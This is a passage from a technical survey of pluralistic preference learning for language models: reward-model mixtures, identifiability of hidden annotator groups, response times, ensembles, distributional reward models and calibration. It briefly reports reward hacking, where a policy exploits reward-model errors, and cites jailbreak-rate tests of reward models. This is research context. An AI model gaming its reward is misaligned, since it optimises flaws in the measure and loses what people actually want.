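Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the votes of annotators who follow strict rubrics reflect the rubric more than their own tastes. In the image dataset, users agreed on 94 percent of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had judged. This is plausible, but the summary model may also have been too weak for group differences to matter. Its accuracy of 59 percent is far below the average majority share of 84 percent in the Reddit data, even allowing for the small number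 of votes per pair, so the model was missing much of what annotators agree on.

### Varying only the strength of preferences

People who prefer the same answer can still differ in how strongly they prefer it. The earlier example in which half the annotators had rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent was a mixture of this type. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, build such differences into DPO. For each comparison, let d be the gap between the two answers in log(π(answer) / starting policy(answer)), with a positive gap favoring the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(β · d) with a fixed β. MixDPO draws the multiplier from a distribution and minimizes

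loss = −log(average of σ(s · d) over random draws of s)

The values of s are drawn from a log-normal or gamma distribution, so they are always positive. Training adjusts this distribution together with the policy. Economists use the same idea, called mixed logit, to model buyers who differ in how much they care about price.

Because s is positive, every draw favors the same answer. MixDPO can represent a population in which some people care a lot and others hardly at all, but not one in which two groups want opposite things. The MixDPO paper acknowledges this limit and describes its subject as preference strength rather than direction.

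MixDPO was tested on human comparisons from three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and deliberately includes controversial topics. Community Alignment was collected to cover different cultures, although the experiment used only its English part. The third is the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. For each dataset, GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' answers to 425 prompts against those of the model before preference training.

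| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Helpful and harmless, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

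The log-normal version won more often than DPO in all six cases, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had both the largest gain, almost 12 points on Community Alignment with Pythia, and the largest loss, 16.7 points on the helpful and harmless data with Llama. Both of its losses on that dataset were significant. The researchers expected little benefit there because the preferences are more uniform. That doesn't explain such a large loss, since a narrow distribution of s should behave like ordinary DPO.

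It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from varying the strength. DPO used a fixed β of 0.1, the common default, while MixDPO started with an average β of 0.1 and could then change that average. In DPO, β also controls how far the policy moves from the starting policy, so part of MixDPO's improvement may come from a better average β. Comparing MixDPO with DPO at a well-chosen β would help separate the two effects.

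The evidence on subgroups has the same problem. On PRISM, MixDPO increased the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But a policy that moves further from its starting point can widen these gaps for every group without representing any group's preferences more faithfully.

### How many components to use

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew roughly how many components to look for. Chakraborty and colleagues created two groups and fitted two reward models. Shen and colleagues used five components for the five HelpSteer2 criteria and ten for the nine RPR criteria. With real annotators, developers don't know the number in advance, and they can't choose it by how well the model fits the training data, because adding a component never makes the best possible fit worse. They can instead hold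 back some comparisons and stop adding components when predictions on those comparisons no longer improve.

When the aim is to predict choices, having too few components usually hurts more than having too many. On RPR, MiCRo's best components were noticeably less accurate when there were one or five components than when there were ten, and accuracy stayed about the same beyond ten. But with more components, the router needed more comparisons with context to learn which one to use. PAL had the same difficulty, since each additional prototype adds another weight to estimate for every new user.

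Surplus components can duplicate others or go unused. Two identical reward models with shares of 0.3 each make the same predictions as one with a share of 0.6. Among MiCRo's ten RPR components, the fourth and tenth were within eight percentage points of each other on all nine criteria. Shen and colleagues found that redundant components tend to get low weights, and they suggest removing those whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. In EM with hard assignment, a component that is assigned no annotators has no data to learn from, so it doesn't change and may never be assigned any.

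An unused component mostly wastes computation when the mixture is used for prediction, because its share is close to zero. It can do real damage under the max-min objective, which ignores shares, because the algorithm might use its updates to increase the reward from a model that represents nobody.

A component made up of careless annotators would be worse still. If they clicked at random, their fitted reward would be about the same for every answer, so no policy could improve on the starting policy for them. If developers measured each group's gain over the starting policy, the smallest gain could never rise above zero, while any change to the policy would incur a KL penalty. The starting policy would then be optimal, so even a few annotators clicking at random would block all preference training. Before using max-min training, developers would therefore need to check that each component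 has enough annotators and predicts their held-out choices better than chance.

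## Whether hidden groups can be recovered from comparisons

If half of all annotators choose answer A over answer B with a probability of 90 percent, and the other half choose B with the same probability, A's expected share of the votes is 50 percent. The expected share is also 50 percent if every annotator is indifferent and picks at random. If each annotator votes only once, developers can't distinguish these two populations, however many votes they collect. Developers who fit a mixture of reward models to such votes could therefore infer two opposed groups when there are none, or fail to detect two real ones.

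### Different populations, identical votes

Comparing more answers doesn't solve the problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for Bradley–Terry annotators whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If half of them have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, a reward gap of d for one half is a gap of −d for the other, and

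½ · σ(d) + ½ · σ(−d) = ½

When two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, the preference share is 50 percent for every pair of answers to every prompt, however strong the preferences are. Indifferent annotators would produce the same shares, so replacing the two groups with them changes none of the preference shares, even within a larger population. The groups are not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine them.

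Single votes contain some information about hidden groups. In the earlier example, where half the annotators had rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent, the preference shares violated the odds condition. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, a violation shows that annotators differ, though not how. Annotators can also differ when the shares satisfy the condition.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much remains open for a single pair. They define an annotator's lean as the probability of preferring a minus the probability of preferring b. The average lean, μ, follows directly from the preference share. The variance of the lean across annotators, τ, measures lasting disagreement between people, and α is the proportion of judgments in which the annotator has no preference and has to toss a coin. The votes restrict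 τ and α only by

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With a preference share of 70 percent, μ is 0.4, so τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84. If τ is 0, every annotator leans mildly toward a. If τ is 0.84, 70 percent always choose a and 30 percent always choose b.

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, illustrates the problem by simulating two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on their pooled choices learned weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 for the preferences within each group. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for each group. In a second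 simulation, the ratio of within-group error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups diverged.

A single model can match the overall preference shares and still predict each group badly, as the earlier example of irreducible error showed. It would make the same errors even if the data named every annotator, so these results don't test whether hidden groups can be recovered. A direct test would fit a mixture model to the pooled votes and check whether it finds the groups.

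The position paper proposes that work on pluralistic alignment should disclose four things:

1. the composition of the subgroups
2. the posterior within each subgroup, meaning the probabilities that remain on its possible preferences once the data have been taken into account
3. the size of the identification gap, or how much the data leave undetermined
4. how sensitive the results are to prior assumptions about the mixture

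The inequalities for τ and α give one way to measure the gap for a single pair. The last requirement matters most for anonymous data. When two possible populations would produce exactly the same votes, collecting more votes never changes how probable one is relative to the other, so the choice between them depends on the researchers' prior assumptions.

### Linking an annotator's choices

A dataset without annotator identities shows how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not whether they are the same people. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without annotator information, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two answers varies across annotators, even with unlimited data.

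Linked choices help because a person's preferences carry over from one choice to the next, while random errors don't. If an indifferent annotator judges a and b twice, the two votes differ half the time. For an annotator in either of the opposed groups, they differ only 18 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that in general

τ / 2 = (how often two annotators disagree) − (how often one annotator disagrees with themselves)

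This difference is 32 percentage points for the opposed groups and zero for the indifferent population.

The formula assumes that preferences stay the same between the two votes and that the errors are independent. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, a random choice will look like a lasting preference. The paper also acknowledges that a lasting difference may not reflect people's values. For example, someone might consistently pick the longer answer just to save effort.

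Two votes from each annotator on the same pair are enough to estimate the average lean and its variance, but not to identify the groups. Suppose that 32 percent of annotators always choose a, 32 percent always choose b, and 36 percent choose at random. Even with three votes from each annotator, this population can't be distinguished from the two opposed groups. With four votes, 68.5 percent of annotators give the same answer every time, compared with 65.6 percent in the opposed groups. Developers would need roughly a thousand annotators to detect that difference.

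Two comparisons per voter can be enough to recover hidden groups if a model relates a voter's choices across different pairs of answers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) again assumes that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per voter is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not how widely utilities are spread. Two comparisons per voter identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. Because the same weights determine both of a voter's choices, developers can learn which tastes go together by varying the features of the answers they compare.

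Knowing the distribution is different from knowing what a particular annotator wants. Recovering one person's weights with Chidambaram and colleagues' approach requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, and the person's choice probability for each comparison. Few annotators will provide enough comparisons, because a reward model based on a language model can have hundreds or thousands of features.

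Without a model connecting different pairs, single votes may not even show which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer b by a reward gap of 1 and 30 percent prefer a by a gap of 3. The average gap favors a by 0.2, yet only 47 percent of votes go to a. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, recover the average by having each user compare the same pair several times on the same task. If p is the user's probability of choosing a, the reward gap is proportional to

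log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The probability that k votes all go to a is p^k, so d repeated votes are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows if reward gaps are bounded and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same known noise level. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the ranking must get right. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate.

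Existing datasets offer few links between comparisons made by the same person. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user, and those votes didn't have to concern the same task. According to Imai and colleagues, about 115 annotators produced the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, but the release doesn't include information about who made each comparison. Each annotator must have made many comparisons, so labeling them with a random number for each person would have preserved the links without revealing anyone's name.

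### Learning more from each vote

When annotators can't vote repeatedly, developers can ask them for more than a choice between two answers. One possibility is a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues show that it reveals α, while repeated votes reveal τ. Three extreme populations show why both may be necessary:

| Population | Choose a when they must choose | Change their answer when asked again | Use the "no preference" option |
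|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between a and b | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer a, half always prefer b | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In simulations, 512 ordinary votes per pair of answers, with up to 64 repeated pairs of votes and 64 votes with the extra option, reliably separated populations of these three kinds. The worst-case guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated pairs of votes and 1,000 votes with the extra option, all on one pair of answers, for 95 percent confidence and a margin of 0.1 around the chosen thresholds. Real datasets have a handful of votes per pair, so developers would have to pool similar pairs and assume that people divide over them in the same way.

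Asking annotators to grade how strongly they prefer one response over another can also help. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one graded comparison per voter identifies as much as two ordinary ones. Intuitively, indifferent annotators would choose grades near the middle, while opposed groups would choose grades near the two ends.

Annotators can also pick the best of three answers, which Chidambaram and colleagues call "ternary preferences". Suppose half the annotators give answers a, b and c rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison then splits the population evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators see all three answers, 44 percent choose a, 12 percent choose b and 44 percent choose c, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. The three-way choice differs because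 the same person must prefer b to both a and c in order to pick it, so a single choice links two comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to preference training. It implies that choices among three answers identify the whole distribution of annotators' weights, even if each annotator makes only one choice. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that annotators choose by the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, and that their weights are independent of the answers they see. The features must also vary freely in every direction around zero, and very large weights must be sufficiently rare. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for correlations between rewards, which can be identified from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise comparisons.

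The paper tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once among phrases describing character traits. EM-DPO, which uses expectation-maximization to train a separate policy for each inferred group, learned from choices between either two or three phrases. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
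|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three phrases helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between the results for hidden and known groups remained. A choice among three options also provides more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain might have occurred even without an identification problem.

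Response times could reveal the strength of a preference without any extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Annotators in the opposed groups from the opening example would take 73 percent as long to decide as indifferent annotators.

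One method uses response times to estimate the population's average preference, even if each anonymous annotator votes only once. It counts each choice as plus or minus a weight, depending on which option was chosen, and the weight is large for very fast choices and close to zero for very slow ones. But the average is zero both when two groups' opposing preferences cancel out and when all annotators are indifferent, so the estimate doesn't reveal the groups, even though response times differ between the two cases.

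The method assumes all annotators share a threshold. If they don't, a cautious person with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty person with none. Reading time is another difficulty when answers run to hundreds of words, although the paper discusses an adjustment for time not spent deciding. The method was tested on synthetic data and on people's choices between payments at different dates. Standard alignment datasets don't record response times. An earlier economics paper, *Time Will Tell* (2018), gives a condition on response times under which choices reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise.

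Each comparison may also carry little information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes 31,854 perceptual comparisons by 25 people. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information per comparison about the size of the difference between the two options, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice itself.

### When the true groups matter

A mixture can be useful even if its components don't correspond to real groups. Two mixtures that give the same preference share for every pair predict new anonymous votes equally well. The identification problem therefore doesn't matter when developers only want to predict such votes, or want the weighted votes of several reward models to match those of the annotators (pairwise calibration). The components can also serve as starting points for personalization, because developers can use a new user's linked choices to tell which components fit.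 The components need to cover the user's tastes, but their group shares don't have to be right.

The true groups matter when developers care about who gains and who loses. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an objective that favors equality should choose the first answer. Developers can't tell which answer that is from one comparison per annotator. Always producing answer *a* harms no one if everyone is indifferent, but it gives half of a divided population the answer they dislike.

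Any method that protects the worst-off group has this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues train a shared policy to minimize the largest regret, which is the reward a group loses compared with its own best policy. Regret depends only on reward differences within a group, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point, as the max-min objective does. On simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, with 32 questions per user, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO policy. But these regrets are for the groups the algorithm found. On the personality data, the paper reports regrets for four groups, although the researchers simulated only three personalities.

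For disagreements in general, Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out random variation, personalizing when differences between people persist, and asking for more information or abstaining when people have no clear preference. If two populations produce identical votes but require different actions, any rule based on those votes will select the wrong action at least half the time for one of them.

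### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, avoid the problem by not trying to recover groups at all. Their method, P3L, learns from comparisons between recorded behaviors of simulated robots and vehicles:

1. A network converts each behavior into a list of features, without using the votes.
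2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the features of the rejected behavior from those of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most.
3. The method keeps each direction and its opposite as possible rewards, since some users may want more of a quality and others less.
4. A new user compares several pairs. Each possible reward gets a weight according to how well it predicts those choices, and the developers train a policy on the weighted sum.

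The crowd's votes have little influence on the directions. Reversing a vote only flips the sign of a difference, and the analysis uses products of differences, in which the signs cancel. The votes matter only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first and which is close to zero in an evenly split population of exact opposites. P3L therefore learns mostly how the behaviors differ, and the new user's linked choices supply the information about preferences.

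The researchers also tested a version that uses annotator identities to learn better features. In the kitchen tasks, each simulated user wanted a robot arm to do one thing, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The table shows how accurately each method predicted a new user's choices and, after the slash, how often the resulting policy succeeded.

| Possible tasks | Single reward model | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
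|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% / 27% | 90% / 33% | 100% / 83% |
| 3 | 53% / 18% | 83% / 24% | 84% / 80% |
| 4 | 55% / 0% | 72% / 5% | 78% / 66% |

Without identities, P3L still predicted choices much better than a single reward model, but its policies rarely did what the user wanted. With three possible tasks, adding identities improved prediction accuracy by less than two percentage points but more than tripled the success rate. Leaving out identities did much less harm in a simpler task, where a simulated arm had to reach one of four goals. Average reward there was 28.6 without identities and 31.7 with them, compared with 16.7 for a single reward model.

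## Posterior diversity: keeping many rewards instead of one

The method of Kalra and colleagues keeps several possible rewards in play until a new user's choices favor some of them. Other methods also keep several well-supported rewards or answers instead of only the best-scoring one. Posterior diversity is a convenient name for this, because a posterior consists of the probabilities that remain once someone has taken the data into account. The name covers three ideas that are easy to confuse:

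- Uncertainty about one reward: a single true reward exists, but limited data leave several candidates plausible.
- A distribution over people's rewards: different people have different rewards, and developers want to keep more than one of them.
- Variety in the answers: the trained policy gives different answers to the same prompt on different occasions.

Suppose three quarters of a population always prefer answer a to answer b, and the rest always prefer b. Someone with no prior opinion who sees eight votes, six of them for a, should estimate a's share at 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. After 800 votes with the same split, the estimate is 75 percent and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. The extra votes remove nearly all the uncertainty about the share, but a quarter of the population still prefers b. Uncertainty about a reward should therefore shrink as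 data accumulate, while a distribution over people's rewards should stay as wide as their disagreement. How often the trained policy produces b is a separate question that depends heavily on β.

### Uncertainty about one reward

Bayesian reward inference gives every possible reward a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability of the recorded votes under that reward:

posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) · Π_j σ(r(preferred answer in comparison j) − r(rejected answer in comparison j))

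There are too many possible rewards to list, so researchers draw a random sample in which more probable rewards appear more often. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx) works this way. Developers can then evaluate a policy under each sampled reward to see how badly it might plausibly do.

The formula assumes that one reward produced all the votes. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of 2 in favor of a and the other half have a gap of 2 in favor of b. As votes accumulate, the posterior concentrates around a gap of zero, which would mean that every annotator is indifferent between a and b, even though none of them is.

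In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested B-REx on two simulated groups that compared numbers between 0 and 1. Both groups valued numbers below 0.8 at face value, but one valued higher numbers at twice face value and the other considered them worthless. They then used a small set of choices from each group to select the best reward for that group from the B-REx sample. The sample contained a good reward for the group that liked high numbers but not for the other.

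Reward ensembles are a way to represent uncertainty that takes less computation. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and treat differences between their scores as a sign that the data don't determine the reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine the scores: average them, use the lowest, or reduce the average when the models differ widely.

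The main purpose of an ensemble is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. Researchers often study this with a large "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that optimizing a policy against a smaller reward model raises the gold reward at first but eventually lowers it.

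Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both to train policies and to pick the best of several answers. Ensembles reduced the damage from strong optimization more than individual reward models did. They worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in the seed for the final training stage. But even the better ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

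Adding more reward models to the ensemble doesn't solve this, because averaging can't remove the errors they all share. Suppose that half the variance in each model's errors comes from shared mistakes and half from independent ones. Averaging five models cuts the variance by 40 percent, and no number of models can cut it by more than 50 percent. Optimization then pushes the policy toward answers that every model overrates. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which proposes a defense that doesn't need several reward models, also describes ensembles as helpful but insufficient.

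Ensembles offer even less protection against conflicts between people, because every member learns from the same pooled votes. In the story-feedback example, every member would rank the mixed answer first if given plenty of data, as the single model did. Using the ensemble's lowest score would guard against some random errors, but not against a compromise that all the members learned.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

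Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, is designed for disagreement. Its reward model gives each answer a whole distribution of scores, to cover the values that different people or criteria would assign to it. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean m(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the two answers' scores are independent:

P(a over b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

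Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76 percent prefer a. Raising b's standard deviation to 3 lowers this to 62 percent. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Another version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate, with few in between.

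Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that this spread reflects hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it may remain even with unlimited votes. Hidden context includes random error, however, so the spread doesn't prove lasting disagreement.

To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

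An r² of 1 would mean that the answers explain all the variation in scores. On the data of Bai and colleagues, the normal version's r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The model therefore detected the mixture of instructions without labels for which instruction each crowdworker had followed.

The next test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had a safe answer and a jailbroken answer to the same prompt. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the jailbroken answer higher. The researchers also measured how often each model picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

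They scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution to discourage answers with a wide spread. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this is m − 2.33 · s. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article had a higher mean score than a refusal but also a wider spread, because it was both helpful and harmful. If the refusal had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the article had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, their first percentiles would be −1.2 and −2.5, so the refusal would score higher.

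| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

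The best version cut the jailbreak rate nearly in half relative to the standard model trained on both kinds of data, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The gain came from the penalty on spread. When the researchers scored answers by their mean alone, both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the standard one.

The smallest test set consistent with all these jailbreak rates has 187 pairs. If the test set was that size, the fall from 25.1 to 13.4 percent is almost three standard errors and probably real, while the fall to 20.3 percent could easily be chance. The researchers tested only how reward models scored existing answers. A policy trained against the first percentile might learn to give harmful answers to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow spread.

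Penalizing spread works here because the divisive answers are the dangerous ones. In the college-admissions example, it could instead count against an answer with information that a minority badly needs. If most candidate answers leave out the Pell Grant and students like those answers about equally, the answer that mentions the grant will have the widest spread, and the penalty would lower its score further.

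### Keeping whole rewards

Separate distributions for each answer also don't show which opinions belong together. Suppose answers A and B are each worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, while C is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. If the groups are equally large, all three answers have the same distribution. But giving A and then B serves only the first group, while giving B and then C gives each group one answer it values. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues criticize distributional preference learning for this in tasks with several steps, and say that the problem doesn't matter for a single chatbot answer.

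Their alternative, Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), keeps a population of complete rewards or policies. For rewards, it works as follows:

1. Start with a random set of candidate rewards.
2. Put the recorded votes in random order. Go through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that agree with each vote. If none of the remaining candidates agrees, keep them all and move on.
3. When one candidate is left or the votes run out, add a surviving candidate to the next population. Reshuffle the votes and repeat until that population is full.
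4. Add small random changes to the new candidates and start again from step 2.

When two votes conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle determines which candidates survive. Different shuffles therefore favor different groups, so the population doesn't have to converge on a compromise. In the test with numbers between 0 and 1, POPL found a good reward for each group.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call a policy Pareto-optimal if it agrees with at least one vote that every competing policy gets wrong. They prove that each group's best policy meets this condition if the votes contain no errors. Real votes can contain mistakes, and a policy could also qualify by agreeing with one, so the method may keep policies that represent nobody.

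On the same jailbreak test, POPL adjusted only the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-2-7B. Scoring each answer by the population's average reward gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6 percent and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1 percent. Scoring by the tenth percentile instead gave 15.0 and 65.7 percent. The best distributional model had a jailbreak rate of 13.4 percent, but on 187 pairs the difference from 15.0 percent would be only three pairs, so the test doesn't show which method is better. POPL has the practical advantage of working with an existing reward model, and it reportedly took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

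B-REx also produces a set of rewards, but using the tenth percentile instead of the average lowered its jailbreak rate only from 28.3 to 27.8 percent. Helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5 to 50.4 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The sampled rewards probably differed because of uncertainty about one compromise, not because some favored helpfulness and others harmlessness, so using the tenth percentile penalized that uncertainty.

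### Separating disagreement from ignorance

A reward model used on new prompts should ideally represent both disagreement and its own uncertainty. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (ACL 2026) attempt this in *PRISM*, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human comparisons. Their reward model consists of several components, called experts, on top of a frozen language model. Expert k gives each answer a mean score m_k and a standard deviation s_k. Differences between the experts' means represent disagreement, and a large standard deviation represents uncertainty.

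Training has two stages. In the first, the experts learn from pairwise comparisons, using an approximation for the probability that expert k assigns to a recorded choice:

P_k(a over b) ≈ σ((m_k(a) − m_k(b)) / √(1 + 0.39 · (s_k(a)² + s_k(b)²)))

With a mean gap of 2 and no uncertainty, this probability is 88 percent. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 73 percent. A larger standard deviation also reduces how much a comparison changes the expert's mean scores. Each expert can therefore learn mainly from the kinds of comparison it predicts well.

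In the second stage, the developers freeze the experts and train a router like MiCRo's to weight them. The predicted preference share is an average over all pairs of experts, with one expert scoring a and another scoring b. Comparing scores across experts is questionable, because the first stage only teaches each expert the differences between its own scores. Adding 5 to all of one expert's mean scores would not change its own predictions, but it would change how its scores compare with another expert's.

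Zhou and colleagues tested PRISM on the HelpSteer2 and RPR criteria. Its average accuracy was 79.1 percent on HelpSteer2 and 83.2 percent on RPR, each about one percentage point higher than MiCRo's. Its lead over the single reward model was larger, but the same caveat applies as for MiCRo, because PRISM also had extra context.

To check whether the standard deviations reflect a lack of relevant training data, the researchers compared results on HelpSteer2 and RewardBench, which PRISM had not trained on. The average variance was 25 percent higher on RewardBench. The unfamiliarity of the answers could explain the increase, but the two datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. A better test would add training data similar to the unfamiliar answers and see whether the uncertainty shrinks.

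The design also makes it unlikely that the standard deviation cleanly separates conflicting votes from too few votes. According to the paper's appendix, an expert's uncertainty increases when votes conflict, and the first stage relies on this to make experts specialize. The main experiments simulate conflict by mixing criteria, so they don't show whether the experts would match different groups of people.

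Zhou and colleagues also trained three policies, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against these rewards. The policies' win rates against a set of baseline answers peaked early and then collapsed with a single Bradley–Terry reward, but stayed stable with PRISM. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a test with difficult prompts, the three policies scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 after training with PRISM, compared with 2.3, 4.05 and 19.1 with the single reward.

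Part of this advantage may come from PRISM's capped reward. That reward was the probability of beating a baseline answer, which can't exceed one, while the single reward model gave a raw score with no upper limit. A cap limits how much a policy can gain from an answer with an absurdly high score. Converting the single model's score into the same kind of probability would have made the comparison fairer.

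### Matching vote shares with a few rewards

In their 2025 paper, Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover groups or measure ignorance. They look for a small set of reward models that reproduces the annotators' votes. If reward model j has weight w_j and the weights add up to one, the ensemble predicts

predicted share for a over b = total weight of the reward models with r_j(a) > r_j(b)

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this prediction equals P(a over b) for every pair. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared error, averaged over random prompts and random pairs of answers from the starting policy, is at most ε.

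Only the order of each model's scores counts, so each reward model always ranks the same response higher in a given pair. In the story-feedback example, two reward models, one with each group's ranking, match every share exactly when weighted 0.55 and 0.45, which the best single Bradley–Terry fit could not do.

Giving every annotator their own reward model would always achieve perfect calibration, but it would require as many models as people. For m answers to a single prompt, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings are enough, or 46 for ten answers. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find such rankings efficiently (in polynomial time) for every set of preference shares unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

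The proof relies on the problem of checking whether any population of consistent people could have produced a given set of shares. With three answers this is easy, because it only requires checking that the shares around the cycle add up to no more than 200 percent in either direction. With many answers it becomes very hard, because a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to find the order that violates the fewest statements in a given set of the form "x comes before y", which is a famously difficult problem.

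Approximate calibration requires surprisingly few reward models, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't have to ask everyone. Choose k annotators at random and give each of their rewards a weight of 1/k. If the true share for a pair is p, the share in this panel has an average squared error of

p · (1 − p) / k ≤ 1 / (4k)

The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs. Since panels meet this bound on average, at least one panel must meet it. A panel of 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, is therefore enough to achieve an error of ε, regardless of how many annotators or prompts there are.

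With eight reward models, the bound on the squared error is 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to 10 points takes 25 models, and reducing it to 5 points takes 100. The theorem shows only that such a panel exists, and developers can't draw it directly because they never see any annotator's full reward.

A low average error can also hide the loss of a small minority. Removing a group that makes up 5 percent of the population changes each predicted share by at most 5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error of a perfectly calibrated ensemble. A random panel of eight would miss such a group completely about two thirds of the time.

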